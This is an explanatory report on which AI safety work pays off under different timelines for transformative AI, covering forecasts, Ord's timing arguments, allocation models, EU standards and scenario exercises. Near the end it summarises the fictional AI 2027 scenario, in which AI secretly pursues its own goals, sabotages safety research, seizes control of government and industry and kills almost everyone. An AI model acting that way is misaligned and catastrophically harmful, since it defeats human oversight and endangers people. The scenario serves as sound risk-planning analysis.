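# Which AI safety research stays useful for decades, and which takes too long to finish

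## What does it mean for safety research to stay useful for decades?

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues goals that nobody meant it to have. Much of it concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend. Technical researchers run experiments on existing models, look for ways to check what a model has learned, or work on the mathematics of how goal-directed systems reason. Others write standards, draft regulation, or study how companies and states might agree on limits. All of them have plenty to do on present systems, but many are concerned with systems that nobody has built yet.

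Those systems are usually called transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord sets the threshold at AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Estimates of when such AI will arrive are called timelines. The best ones are probability distributions, which spread the chances over many years instead of naming one date. The window is the time until transformative AI arrives.

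Preparatory work has to produce results within the window, or soon after. In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin (2026), Ord called transformative AI "the deadline for alignment". A method for aligning powerful systems helps nobody if it arrives after a misaligned one has taken control. If the transition goes well, AI systems that have doubled the speed of research can probably finish a slow human project's work in a few years. A late result may keep some value, since the transition could take years and people will still need rules afterwards. But planning for a late result means assuming that the danger will pass without it.

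### Wrong problem, replaced technology, unfinished work

Suppose a researcher begins a ten-year safety project today. It can come to nothing in three quite separate ways.

A researcher may pick the wrong problem because she has to choose before anyone can see the problem well. Ord called this nearsightedness in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, a research group, on when to do work against existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe). In his example, someone spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. It later becomes clear that AI was not the most pressing danger, that some other part of AI was, that policy mattered more than research, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway for their own reasons. Her reasoning was sound, but someone choosing later would have chosen better.

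A researcher may also choose the right problem but study a kind of AI system that engineers later stop building, in which case her results can lose their point. Ord notes that nine years before his 2026 essay there were no large language models (systems trained on huge amounts of text, which now dominate the field) and no transformers, the network design on which those models run. Experts did not foresee the change with any confidence. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked AI experts in 2012 and 2013 which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, and let them tick as many as they liked. Of those who responded, 47.9% ticked cognitive science, 39.6% ticked artificial neural networks, the basis of today's leading systems, and 32.5% ticked methods that were still completely unknown. The options overlapped and the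 list was meant partly to get people thinking, so the ranking deserves little weight, but the lack of any majority deserves more. A safety researcher who wanted to tailor her work to the coming technology in 2013 had no expert consensus on what that technology would be.

Or she may be right about both and run out of time. Some research seems to require steps done in order, so adding researchers does little to finish it sooner. In 2014, Ord compared this to building a skyscraper, where builders need the structure of one storey before they can start on the next.

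The time left before transformative AI affects these dangers in opposite ways. A long window leaves more time for the important problem to turn out to be a different one and for engineers to change the technology. A short window leaves less time for either, but it cuts off slow projects. A foundational theory that needs twenty years could be very valuable if transformative AI is forty years away, and almost worthless if it is five years away. Roughly the reverse is true of work closely fitted to this year's models. So whether a project counts as "useful for decades" depends on when transformative AI arrives as well as on the project itself.

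### The horizon in 2014

When Ord wrote his first essay, the answer looked like two or three decades. He took this estimate from Müller and Bostrom's survey, which circulated before its formal publication. Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people and received 170 responses (Ord gives 174). They asked for the years by which respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", assuming no major disaster interrupted science. They defined the term as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

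The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Among the 29 respondents from a list of the hundred most cited AI authors, the median year for even odds was 2050. Ord derived a window of 25 to 35 years from these results, which is within the roughly 15 to 40 years that count as a multi-decade horizon in this kind of planning.

That figure is less reliable than it looks. About two thirds of the responses came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted, and the largest group came from meetings on artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities), whose participants were committed to building it. Answers also varied widely. The mean year for even odds was 2081, four decades after the median, because a minority named very distant dates, and 28 respondents said that they would never reach 90% confidence. Müller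 and Bostrom themselves remark that predictions about AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, whenever they are made, and a median of 2040 from people answering in 2012 and 2013 fits that pattern.

Experts had also been much more sceptical a few years before. At a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, the organisers asked how soon machines could simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 answers, 100 were "more than 50 years" or "never".

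### Forecasts in 2026

In March 2026, Ord's median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI was 2038. He gave it a 10% chance of arriving within three years, about a 20% chance of arriving within five, and a 10% chance of taking more than a century.

Ord's median year is 2038, only slightly earlier than the 2040 median in the 2014 survey. The time left until the median year has fallen from 26 years to 12, almost entirely because time has passed. But these figures understate the change, because the two forecasts are for different milestones. The surveyed experts were forecasting a machine that can do most jobs as well as a typical person, while Ord is forecasting one that could take over the world, which is a higher bar.

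Other forecasts moved much faster. Ord reports that on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, the average expected wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. He also describes two surveys by Grace and colleagues, who asked thousands of AI researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The expected wait shortened by about 30% between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, though individual answers still ranged from years to centuries.

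*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a later middle estimate, based on a survey of a standing panel in April and May. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much to run as the human labour would. The forecast is for the year when most of the panel will agree that such a system exists.

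The median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100. If it does, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The panel's superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting world events, gave 2047. Multiplying the experts' conditional chances by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, though medians of separate answers do not combine exactly. On these numbers, a window of more than two decades is more likely than not.

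The AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, is at the other end. It forecasts a series of milestones, none of which exactly matches Ord's definition of transformative AI. An "Automated Coder" is an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" is an AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. A later milestone is AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

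In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive during 2027. It gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually everything will exist before 2028. In March, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, had given AI of that level only a 27% chance of arriving by 2028, with a median of 2030.

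The main influence on them was a report by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, which had spent eleven weeks with internal data from the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (November 2026). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. Lifland and colleagues calculated that progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help, and then extrapolated several trends. The simple extrapolations reached the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that matched the 1.7 figure, gave a median of February 2027.

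This evidence is serious, but it is recent and comes from one company. Scripps News, in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, noted that Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could publish and that METR's team disagreed on some points. The forecasters' model also did badly. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup of that size by November, and the forecasters have not settled on an explanation.

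The group has made other large revisions within a year. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. By the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo had moved his median for the Automated Coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Such changes may well be proper responses to news, but when forecasts shift by years within months, it is risky to plan as if the latest one is right.

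An AI that does AI research would also take time to change the world. Ord told Wiblin that a brilliant system fresh from training might resemble a brilliant graduate, who still needs experience that can only be gained on the job. He guessed that gaining it could take from six months to twenty years, depending on the job. He repeated his median of 2038 but said he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months. They spoke in July, four months before METR's report, so his estimates there don't reflect the new evidence.

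The late forecasts may be too late, because most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, followed by AI experts. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also seems to have underestimated progress. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, four times out of five, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported a model already close to that level, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. This is a reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but it is hard to say by how much, since a year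 and a half of forecasting errors is weak evidence about the 2040s.

### One window among several

A window of decades was the central expectation in 2014. In 2026 it is one possibility among several, and forecasters disagree widely about how likely it is. Ord gives a 50% chance that transformative AI comes after 2038. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures imply a roughly 60% chance that AGI, as the institute defines it, will not arrive by 2050. Lifland and colleagues expect the decisive steps within about a year, although Brendan Halstead, in the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave a 20% chance that even coding would not be fully automated by January 2035.

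Ord argues that this disagreement should widen anyone's distribution, because a narrow one implies that many well-informed people have almost no chance of being right. Individual forecasters often have wide distributions anyway. Kokotajlo is among the best-known advocates of short timelines, and in March he thought AI at the level of top experts would more likely than not arrive by 2030, but his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some year after 2050.

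The length of the window also depends partly on what governments and companies choose to do. The AI Futures Project now assumes in its forecasts that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and Lifland and colleagues want the industry to pause and governments to agree on limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for companies to slow down. If governments or companies did hold development back for long, a researcher who accepted 2027 as the technically feasible date could still have many years to finish slow work.

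## How do researchers sort safety work by when it pays off?

A researcher who doesn't know how much time is left can still ask which projects would lose value if she delayed them. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), Ord compared an hour of work done now with an hour of the same kind of work done decades later. He identified nearsightedness as a reason to wait, and four reasons to start early: course setting, self-improvement, growth and serial depth.

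### Reasons to wait and reasons to start early

Other things being equal, direct work (research or policy aimed at the risk itself) is worth more the later someone does it, because it is hard to choose the right work while a danger is far off. This difficulty is called nearsightedness. Ord doesn't fully excuse a researcher who chooses early and picks the wrong problem. He grants that nobody could expect her to foresee the future, but says she exposed herself to bad luck needlessly by not waiting.

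Course setting means finding a better direction for a long effort and switching to it. Ord imagines a movement that trains specialists in one particular risk when it should be training people who could work on many. If someone notices this in the second year, the movement can redirect nearly all the training still to come, but by the twentieth year a generation of people already has the wrong skills.

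Self-improvement covers anything that makes a person or an organisation lastingly more capable. A student who plans to get a degree should usually get it early, so that she has more years to use it. Ord also counts political influence and better time management, provided the gains take little effort to maintain. For organisations, he stresses reducing the risk of collapse.

Growth means using labour now to have more labour later. Money invested at a few per cent above inflation buys about twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruiting can bring in far more, because recruits recruit others. Ord thought a movement could grow by 10% a year or more until it had reached most of the people who were easy to interest, and that an hour spent recruiting early on could well bring in a hundred hours of labour later. He also warned that a movement that grows too fast may drift from its values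 or fall apart.

Serial depth is the time needed to complete the longest chain of steps in which each depends on the one before. Ord was less sure of this reason for starting early than of any other. He linked it to *The Mythical Man-Month*, Fred Brooks's book on why adding programmers to a late software project fails to rescue it. If deep research has many stages that must be done in order, it may need to begin long before the deadline. But the business examples Ord knew ran to a couple of years at most, and he couldn't say how early safety research would need to start.

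He concluded that general-purpose resources, such as money, influence and committed people, should mostly come first, because a movement can use them on whatever the problem turns out to be. Specific research should mostly come later, but early enough to finish any steps that must be done in sequence. He expected the best career advice to change over the decades. At first it might be to help with movement building or course setting, then to gather flexible resources, and then to do specialist technical work.

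### How big is the difference?

Ord thought it "quite plausible" that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He pointed out that early researchers might choose the wrong problem, and that later tools might make the same work much easier. He found it just as plausible that an hour spent on growth or on finding a better direction could produce ten times as much value. He doesn't say whether the two figures share a baseline. If they do, the two ways of spending an hour differed in value by a factor of a hundred.

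Ord made these judgements without measuring anything. He called his treatment qualitative and hoped someone would build quantitative models.

The figures also assume a window of 25 to 35 years, and growth depends heavily on its length. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note from a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates that the effective altruism community grew by 10 to 25% a year in the past. (Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and Ord was writing largely for them.) At those rates, an hour of labour compounds to between 11 and 265 hours over 25 years, a range that includes Ord's hundred. Over the 12 years from 2026 to his present median of 2038, it compounds to between 3 and 15. Recruiting may still be a good use of an hour, especially if one talk brings in several people, but compounding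 no longer gives it close to a hundredfold return.

Ord did allow for some early direct research. A field may need such research to learn whether a risk is credible and which parts of the risk matter. Early results can also give a subject enough academic standing to attract mainstream researchers. A movement that stayed abstract for long would struggle to raise money or keep its members. Ord valued this early research for its effect on the field's direction and growth.

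The Global Priorities Project shared a copy on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, where some commenters wanted more direct work. One argued that concrete research teaches things that theorising would not, and compared it to how some programmers try something small and see how it goes before deciding what to do next. The same reader thought that talk about doing research attracts people who like to talk about it, and that interesting research is a better way to attract people who want to do research. Movements can also disband and people can lose interest, so it can be unwise to save good work for later. An outstanding AI researcher should probably do AI research whatever the general advice.

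The reply about learning is the strongest objection to Ord's ordering. If people find out which problems matter mainly by working on them, then direct research is one of the main ways to choose a direction, and a movement that postpones it will choose badly. Ord concedes part of this in his exceptions, but neither he nor the commenters had evidence on how much research those exceptions justify.

### When the date is uncertain

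Ord's plan works best if everyone knows roughly how much time is left. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, replied that uncertainty about the date strengthens the case for early direct work. Only people working today can prepare for AI that arrives soon, while many more people will have years to prepare if it arrives late. Since additional work on a problem tends to have diminishing returns, an hour spent preparing for early arrival can be worth more than the probability of early arrival suggests.

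Cotton-Barratt then built the kind of model that Ord had asked for. He compared AI that arrives within 20 years with AI that arrives 20 to 70 years out. He assumed that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total work done, which makes the value of one more hour inversely proportional to that total. To compare an hour aimed at early AI with an hour aimed at late AI, he multiplied three ratios:

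- how likely early AI is compared with late AI (median estimate 0.22);
- how well today's work can fit the early problem compared with the late one (1.5);
- how much more work the late problem will receive in total (10).

The product is 3.3, so direct research aimed at early AI was estimated to be about three times as valuable as direct research aimed at later AI, even though the estimators thought early AI was less than a quarter as likely.

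His second model counted only growth, on the assumption that work done now keeps attracting more work in proportion. In that model, the late case scored about one and a half times as high as the early case. Cotton-Barratt concluded that work for a distant AI is useful mainly because it attracts people and attention, which fits Ord's advice. He also concluded that work for an early AI needs to be direct.

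Both models depend on guesses by five to eight researchers at Cotton-Barratt's own institute. In the first model, the lowest guesses multiply to about 0.12 and the highest to about 153, so it can support either conclusion. He noted that switching from one person's estimates to another's might reverse the answer.

The value of self-improvement depends just as much on dates. Trevor Levin, on the blog Multiplier (2026), asks whether someone should spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy if it would make her 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033 and her influence stops then, seven years of work without the degree would achieve as much as five years at 1.4 times the effect with it.

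But the important decisions about AI won't all be made at once. Levin uses an estimate from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who puts 15% of their importance before 2029, 45% between 2029 and 2036, and the rest later. By this estimate, the degree is the better choice, because it gives up at most 15 points of importance and gains 40% of 45, which is 18.

Levin adds that one person can probably achieve more in the early years, when few others are working on the problem and it is clearer what needs doing. He therefore triples the weight of the years before 2029 and cuts the weight of those after 2036 to a third. That puts about 44% of the total before 2029 and 43% in the years when the degree would help, which makes getting the degree much worse than skipping it. Levin says that his multipliers may be totally wrong, and without them the degree comes out ahead again. Whether a degree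 is a sound early investment therefore depends on when the decisions will be made and how much one person can affect them.

### Strategies listed by arrival date

Other writers assume a date for the arrival of advanced AI and ask which work would have helped. In *AGI timelines in governance*, Campos (2022) compares AGI arriving before 2030 with AGI arriving later. He is 85% confident that encouraging a security mindset inside the companies building AGI is more promising if it arrives early, and 75% confident of the same for work on how those companies govern themselves. He is 90% confident that general community building is more promising if AGI arrives later.

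Delaney divides the work similarly in *What timelines to act on* (2026). Policy work inside AI companies can matter even if very little time is left. Building a career, growing the safety community, and doing policy work in China and middle powers suit medium or long timelines. Delaney thinks policy work with the US government matters on almost any timeline, whereas Campos was 70% confident that national policy would have no strong effects if AGI came before 2030.

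Forethought uses more detailed scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very likely builds transformative AI, in a world much like the present one and with no binding international agreement on the technology. By 2035, other companies or a government project may have overtaken today's leaders. By 2045, China is as likely as the United States to lead, and AI has long been part of ordinary economic life.

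Detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques are worth most if AI comes by 2027. So are investments in today's leading AI companies, because over a longer period rivals could overtake them or their value could crash. Outreach to school and college students is worth much more if AI comes in 2035 or 2045, as is supporting candidates for state or junior national office, who need time to reach more powerful positions. A strong AI safety community in China would also take many years to develop, and China's attitude is more likely to matter if AI arrives late.

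These lists match work to dates, but planners also need to know which work can safely wait. Delaney gives flexibility as a reason to concentrate on short windows. People who prepare for fast AI will have time to change their plans if it turns out to be slow, but people who prepare for slow AI may get no second chance if it turns out to be fast. This argument is persuasive for work that can wait, but Delaney admits that community building can't be rushed at the end, and Forethought likewise holds that postponing work for long windows often has drawbacks. Each year spent preparing only for fast AI then worsens the prospects if AI is slow. Ord complained more bluntly in January 2026, in a forum thread called *Propose a debate topic*, that what should have been a hedge against early AI had become "more of a full-on bet".

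Some work has to come early for political reasons. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) discusses a period in which AI accelerates its own improvement and technology advances extremely fast. People could leave many of the resulting problems until then, because well-aligned AI systems might solve them. But agreements to share power and improvements to slow-moving institutions are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. Power-sharing needs early work because a country or company that already has a decisive lead has much less reason to bargain.

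### What "medium-term" means in academic work

Academic writers use the terms "near-term", "medium-term" and "long-term" AI mostly to classify technologies and their effects, rather than to group safety work by when it pays off.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that researchers were using "near-term" and "long-term" to mean several different things. They distinguish how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. An algorithm already in use, for example, might entrench inequality for generations, so present technology can have long-term effects. Their examples of medium-term effects include what a sector of the economy might look like in five to ten years. Researchers can use the scheme to describe which questions they are asking, but it doesn't give a date by which an answer would be useful.

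*Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (Baum, 2020) classifies AI by the state of the technology rather than by date. Near-term AI already exists or has a clear path to being built, long-term AI has at least human-level general intelligence, and medium-term AI falls between the two. Baum gives the example of the B-52 bomber, which the US Air Force plans to fly into the 2050s. If engineers installed today's algorithms in one and never replaced them, "near-term" AI would still be in use three decades later. "Long-term" AI could also arrive soon.

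In *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context* (2019), Edward Parson and colleagues define the middle region by AI's effects, as a time when AI might have transformed how people live while remaining mostly under human control. In *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022), Clarke and Whittlestone also sort AI's effects, by whether it changes science, cooperation, power, values, or how people come to know things.

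Baum comes closer to explaining when work pays off in his discussion of institutions. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council still reflect the outcome of the Second World War, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, founded in 1988, remains important. If bodies that govern AI are as durable, decisions about their design could matter throughout the medium term and still matter when human-level AI arrives. Baum found strong support for this idea for governance institutions, but he chose examples that survived. A fair test would also count institutions that failed or became irrelevant.

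The academic paper that comes nearest to sorting interventions is *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021). Stix and Maas argue that research and policy may have a longer "shelf life" than is assumed by people who would rather wait, on the grounds that future AI or politics may differ too much from today's for present work to be relevant. A rule lasts longer if it doesn't presuppose further advances in AI or depend on technical details that those advances would make obsolete. They also think that waiting has a disadvantage, because a young policy field becomes more rigid as interests settle and the public gets used to one way of describing the problem. They don't estimate how long a shelf life is, and they had little reason to rank kinds of work because they wrote to encourage cooperation between two camps of researchers.

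### Kinds of work compared

A reader of Delaney's post suggested a table of specific interventions against possible timelines, with a rough rating in each cell. The table below instead compares the time each kind of work needs with what is lost by delaying it. The table is this report's own synthesis, and its times are rough judgements, except the doubling time for investments, which comes from Ord. "Agent foundations", in the last row, is mathematical and conceptual research on what goal-directed systems are and how they reason.

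| Kind of work | Time to payoff | What could spoil it | Can people postpone it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course setting | Months to a few years, with benefits for as long as the redirected effort lasts | Poor information about a distant danger | Only at a cost, since more effort goes in the wrong direction each year |
| Training and career-building | 2 to 10 years | AI arrives before the person has influence, or her skills prove too narrow | Not if the window is long; if it is very short, direct work may be better |
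| Field-building | 5 to 25 years | A short window, or a movement that grows too fast and loses its purpose | No, because growth needs time to compound |
| Investing money for later | 20 to 30 years to double at ordinary returns | A short window, or a crash in the investments | Partly; later savings have less time to grow |
| Safety policy inside AI companies | Months to a few years | Other companies or a government project take the lead | Not if AI may come soon; otherwise people can return to it |
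| Standards, laws and governance institutions | A few years to set up, then possibly decades in force | Outdated technical assumptions, or a change in politics | Partly; details can wait, but basic choices become harder to change |
| International agreements on AI | Several years to decades | Conflict, or one side gaining a decisive lead | No, because the parties must agree while each still has a reason to |
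| Scenario work | Months to a few years | Events that no scenario included | Partly; later scenarios are better informed, but plans need some early |
| Experiments on present AI models | Months to a few years | Engineers replace the technology | Yes, if the work is meant for distant systems; no, if it protects systems in use |
| Foundational theory, including agent foundations | A decade or more | The theory addresses the wrong problem, or AI arrives before it is finished | Not if its steps must follow one another |

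## What is gained by setting direction, writing standards and building scenarios early?

Course setting loses value every year that people delay switching to a better direction, at a rate that depends on whether the effort is growing.

Suppose a field of constant size will work on a problem for 30 years, and a correction would make its remaining work 10% more productive. The correction gains three years' worth of work if the field makes it at the start, but only one year's worth if it waits until the end of year 20, when ten years of work remain.

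Now suppose the field's effort grows by 10% a year. Most of the work then comes late, and the last ten years contain about 65% of it:

(1.1³⁰ − 1.1²⁰) ÷ (1.1³⁰ − 1) ≈ 0.65

The numerator is the work done after year 20, and the denominator is the work done in all 30 years. A correction after year 20 therefore keeps about 65% of the gain, or 89% at 25% growth.

So growth weakens the argument from timing and even gives some support to waiting, because people will see the danger better in year 20. In the field that grows by 10% a year, waiting is better if today's best correction would do less than 65% as much good as the one people could find later. In the field of constant size, today's correction would have to be less than a third as good. People can also correct course both now and in year 20, which is better than doing only one. A shorter effort strengthens the case for acting early. If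 the effort lasts 12 years, about the time to Ord's median date, a correction after year eight keeps only 47% of the gain from correcting at the start, at 10% growth.

The better reason to act early is that large fields are hard to redirect. A reader, not Ord, gave this reason in a comment summarising the Global Priorities Project essay. At 10% annual growth, the field is 6.7 times its original size by year 20. If only half of it changes direction, the late correction keeps about 33% of the gain, the same share as in a field that never grew.

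Neither Ord nor the commenter measured how hard it is to redirect a field. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gives a small example in episode 50 of *AXRP* (2026), a podcast about AI safety research. By the time he and his colleagues published the scenario, after more than a year of work, the lead author's median date had moved later. They could still easily adjust the figures for computing power, but moving the arrival of superhuman AI to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a great deal of rewriting, so they changed little. A field whose members have built careers and grant programmes on its present direction is presumably much harder to change than one document written by a handful of people.

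### Growth, collapse and drift

The growth rates in these examples, 10% and 25% a year, are the ends of Forethought's range for the effective altruism community. A movement doubles in about seven years at 10% and about three years at 25%. Forethought attributes compounding growth to researchers mentoring new researchers, donors investing money or spending it on recruitment, and earlier findings helping people choose better projects.

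A movement may also die out, drift from its values or lose its resources. Forethought holds that planners can allow for these risks by using a lower growth rate. The adjustment can be large. For example, a movement that grows by 10% a year but has a 5% chance of collapsing each year has an expected growth rate of 4.5% (1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045). Over 25 years its expected size triples, whereas without the risk it would grow almost elevenfold. The expected size is an average over a 28% chance that the movement survives and is almost eleven times its original size, and a 72% chance that it has collapsed and nothing is left.

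Numbers like these give some support to Ord's warning about growing too fast. If the movement recruited harder and grew by 15% a year, but its yearly chance of collapse rose to 10%, its expected growth would fall to 3.5% a year. Drift is harder to express as a rate, because a movement can lose its purpose and still have many members.

Growth also stops. Ord gives the example of an organisation that grows from raising $10,000 a year to a ceiling of $1,000,000 a year. After that it no longer compounds, and he suggests treating the growth as a one-off improvement. An extra hour of recruiting in the early years may then only help the organisation reach its ceiling slightly sooner.

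It also matters whether the growth would have happened anyway. A commenter on Ord's essay distinguished fields that grow because of earlier work from fields that grow because time passes or the technology advances. An early contribution to the first kind makes all later work happen sooner, while an early researcher in the second kind mostly takes easy results that someone else would have found later. The commenter thought that cultured meat might be the first kind and that AI safety was not.

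One example is AI governance, the study of how companies and states should manage AI. About ten years before writing his 2026 essay, Ord first met Allan Dafoe, who was trying to found the field. Ord didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance". The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and Ord reports that many governments want their help.

Ordinary compounding doesn't easily explain growth on that scale. A field of ten people growing by 25% a year would have 93 after a decade, and reaching 300 would take about 40% a year. Much of the growth probably came from outside, as AI became important enough for governments to need advice on it. If so, some field of AI governance would exist today even if Dafoe hadn't tried to found one. The early members contributed by having trained people and finished research ready when the demand arrived. That could be very valuable, but nobody has measured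 it, and Ord's account is a short recollection of a success.

It does show how long founding a field can take. A similar field founded in 2026 would reach the same stage around 2036, two years before Ord's median date for transformative AI. Ord thinks a book needs about five years to have a real effect, and he gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within that time, so he calculates that a book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. On his forecast, a field that needs ten years keeps perhaps a little over half, and it would need a bigger benefit to be worth starting.

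### How long a standard takes

A technical standard is a written specification that companies can follow and auditors can check them against. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, sets out in general terms what makers of high-risk systems must do about matters such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. It relies on standards for the detail. If a company follows a standard that the European Commission has accepted for this purpose, regulators presume that it complies with the parts of the law that the standard covers.

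The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these documents in May 2023, more than a year before the Act came into force, and set a deadline of April 2025, which the two bodies missed. In October 2025, they put the first draft, on quality management, out for public comment and adopted special measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. On that schedule, the work will take about three and a half years from request to publication, instead of the two the Commission had planned.

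Part of the delay is hard to avoid, because experts have to agree on a draft before the public can comment, and a committee has to deal with the comments before anyone can approve the result. Under one of the special measures, a draft that does well enough at the comment stage can skip the separate final vote and go straight to publication, which saves time that recruiting more experts would not have saved.

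If Europe asked for a new set of standards today and they took as long as the previous set, they would arrive in 2030. That is probably early enough on Ord's forecast but probably too late on Lifland's, in which case companies would need rules they can adopt in weeks.

A standard that is ready in time may still cover the wrong technology. The European Commission's first proposal for the AI Act, in 2021, had no separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind today's chatbots. Lawmakers added those rules during the negotiations. Under them, a model counts as posing "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, unless the developer can show otherwise.

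Relying on that number means assuming that training is the main source of a model's abilities. But Ord found that when developers first turned ordinary language models into "reasoning" models, most of the improvement came from letting them think for longer in use. Two models with the same amount of training can therefore differ considerably in ability. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raises similar doubts about whether training compute alone determines capability.

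The forecasters also had trouble applying a scale of security levels for AI companies. Level three means protection against cybercrime syndicates and insider threats, such as disgruntled employees. The scale was written with human attackers in mind, and the forecasters could not tell where to place AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. They judged that OpenAI and Anthropic were not yet secure against such agents and so probably didn't deserve level three. AI agents can be added to the list of attackers, and it will still make sense to name likely attackers and check defences against each.

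The AI Act can be updated in a similar way, since the Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold without a new law. Duties to assess risks, keep records and report serious incidents depend even less on how a model works. This fits Stix and Maas's view of what makes a rule last.

A general rule such as "manage the risks of your system" will apply to any future AI, but it gives engineers almost no practical guidance. Auditors need specific tests, and specific tests go out of date. The European arrangement, with general duties in the law and details in standards that committees revise, is a sensible response to this problem. But it only works if the committees can revise the standards faster than the technology changes, and the first round gives little reason for confidence. Early work on standards therefore seems most valuable for the parts that take a long time to build but can be reused quickly,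 such as trained auditors, reporting channels and the legal power to update a threshold, while the tests themselves can come later.

### Three kinds of scenario work

Some people prepare for AI by writing scenarios of how it might develop and testing plans against them. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland and three colleagues published in April 2025. It is a narrative forecast, a month-by-month story with specific dates and numbers.

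In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain trains AI systems to help with AI research. By early 2026, with their help, the company is making progress in AI software 1.5 times as fast as humans alone could. China steals the company's leading model in early 2027, which narrows the gap between the two countries. Within about a year, the systems go from automating programming to outperforming the best humans at every mental task. Staff see signs that the AI has goals of its own and may be sabotaging safety research. An employee leaks a memo about these signs to *The New York Times*, and a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down.

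The story then has two endings. In one, the race continues, misaligned AI gains control of government and industry, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company uses its few months' lead to switch to a safer way of building AI, and this works.

Lifland acknowledges that any such story is unlikely to be right in its details. The writers wanted it to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, but each added detail makes the whole story less likely. For example, they had to choose particular goals for the AI, and he recalls giving their choice perhaps a 10 or 20% chance of being right.

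Choosing the most likely event every time would not have solved the problem. Lifland imagines a 3% chance each month that something very strange happens. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome would leave it out every month, even though the chance of at least one such event over two years is about 52%. The story would then be too ordinary, and Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably was.

One reason for writing two endings was to find out what success would require. The team tried to write a good ending in which people had much longer than two or three months to solve alignment, but had trouble making any version realistic because they could not find believable political conditions for a long slowdown. Lifland called this a valuable exercise. Writing a detailed scenario can test a plan such as "slow down until it is safe", because the writers have to specify who agrees to it, in which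 month, and why their rivals don't carry on.

In a role-play exercise, different people decide what each government and company will do, whereas a single writer has to decide for all of them. Each player plays a president, a company head or perhaps the AI itself, and a facilitator moves the calendar forward as they respond to one another. The AI Futures Project offers a tabletop exercise of this kind for other groups to run.

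Experiments support using role-play to predict how conflicts turn out. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, described six real conflicts to different groups and asked them to predict the outcome. People using their own judgement were right 28% of the time, and experts in game theory 37% of the time. When groups acted out the parts, their decisions matched the real outcome 64% of the time. This is strong evidence for using role-play in disputes among people, but weaker evidence for using it in exercises about AI, where nobody knows how one of the main players would behave.

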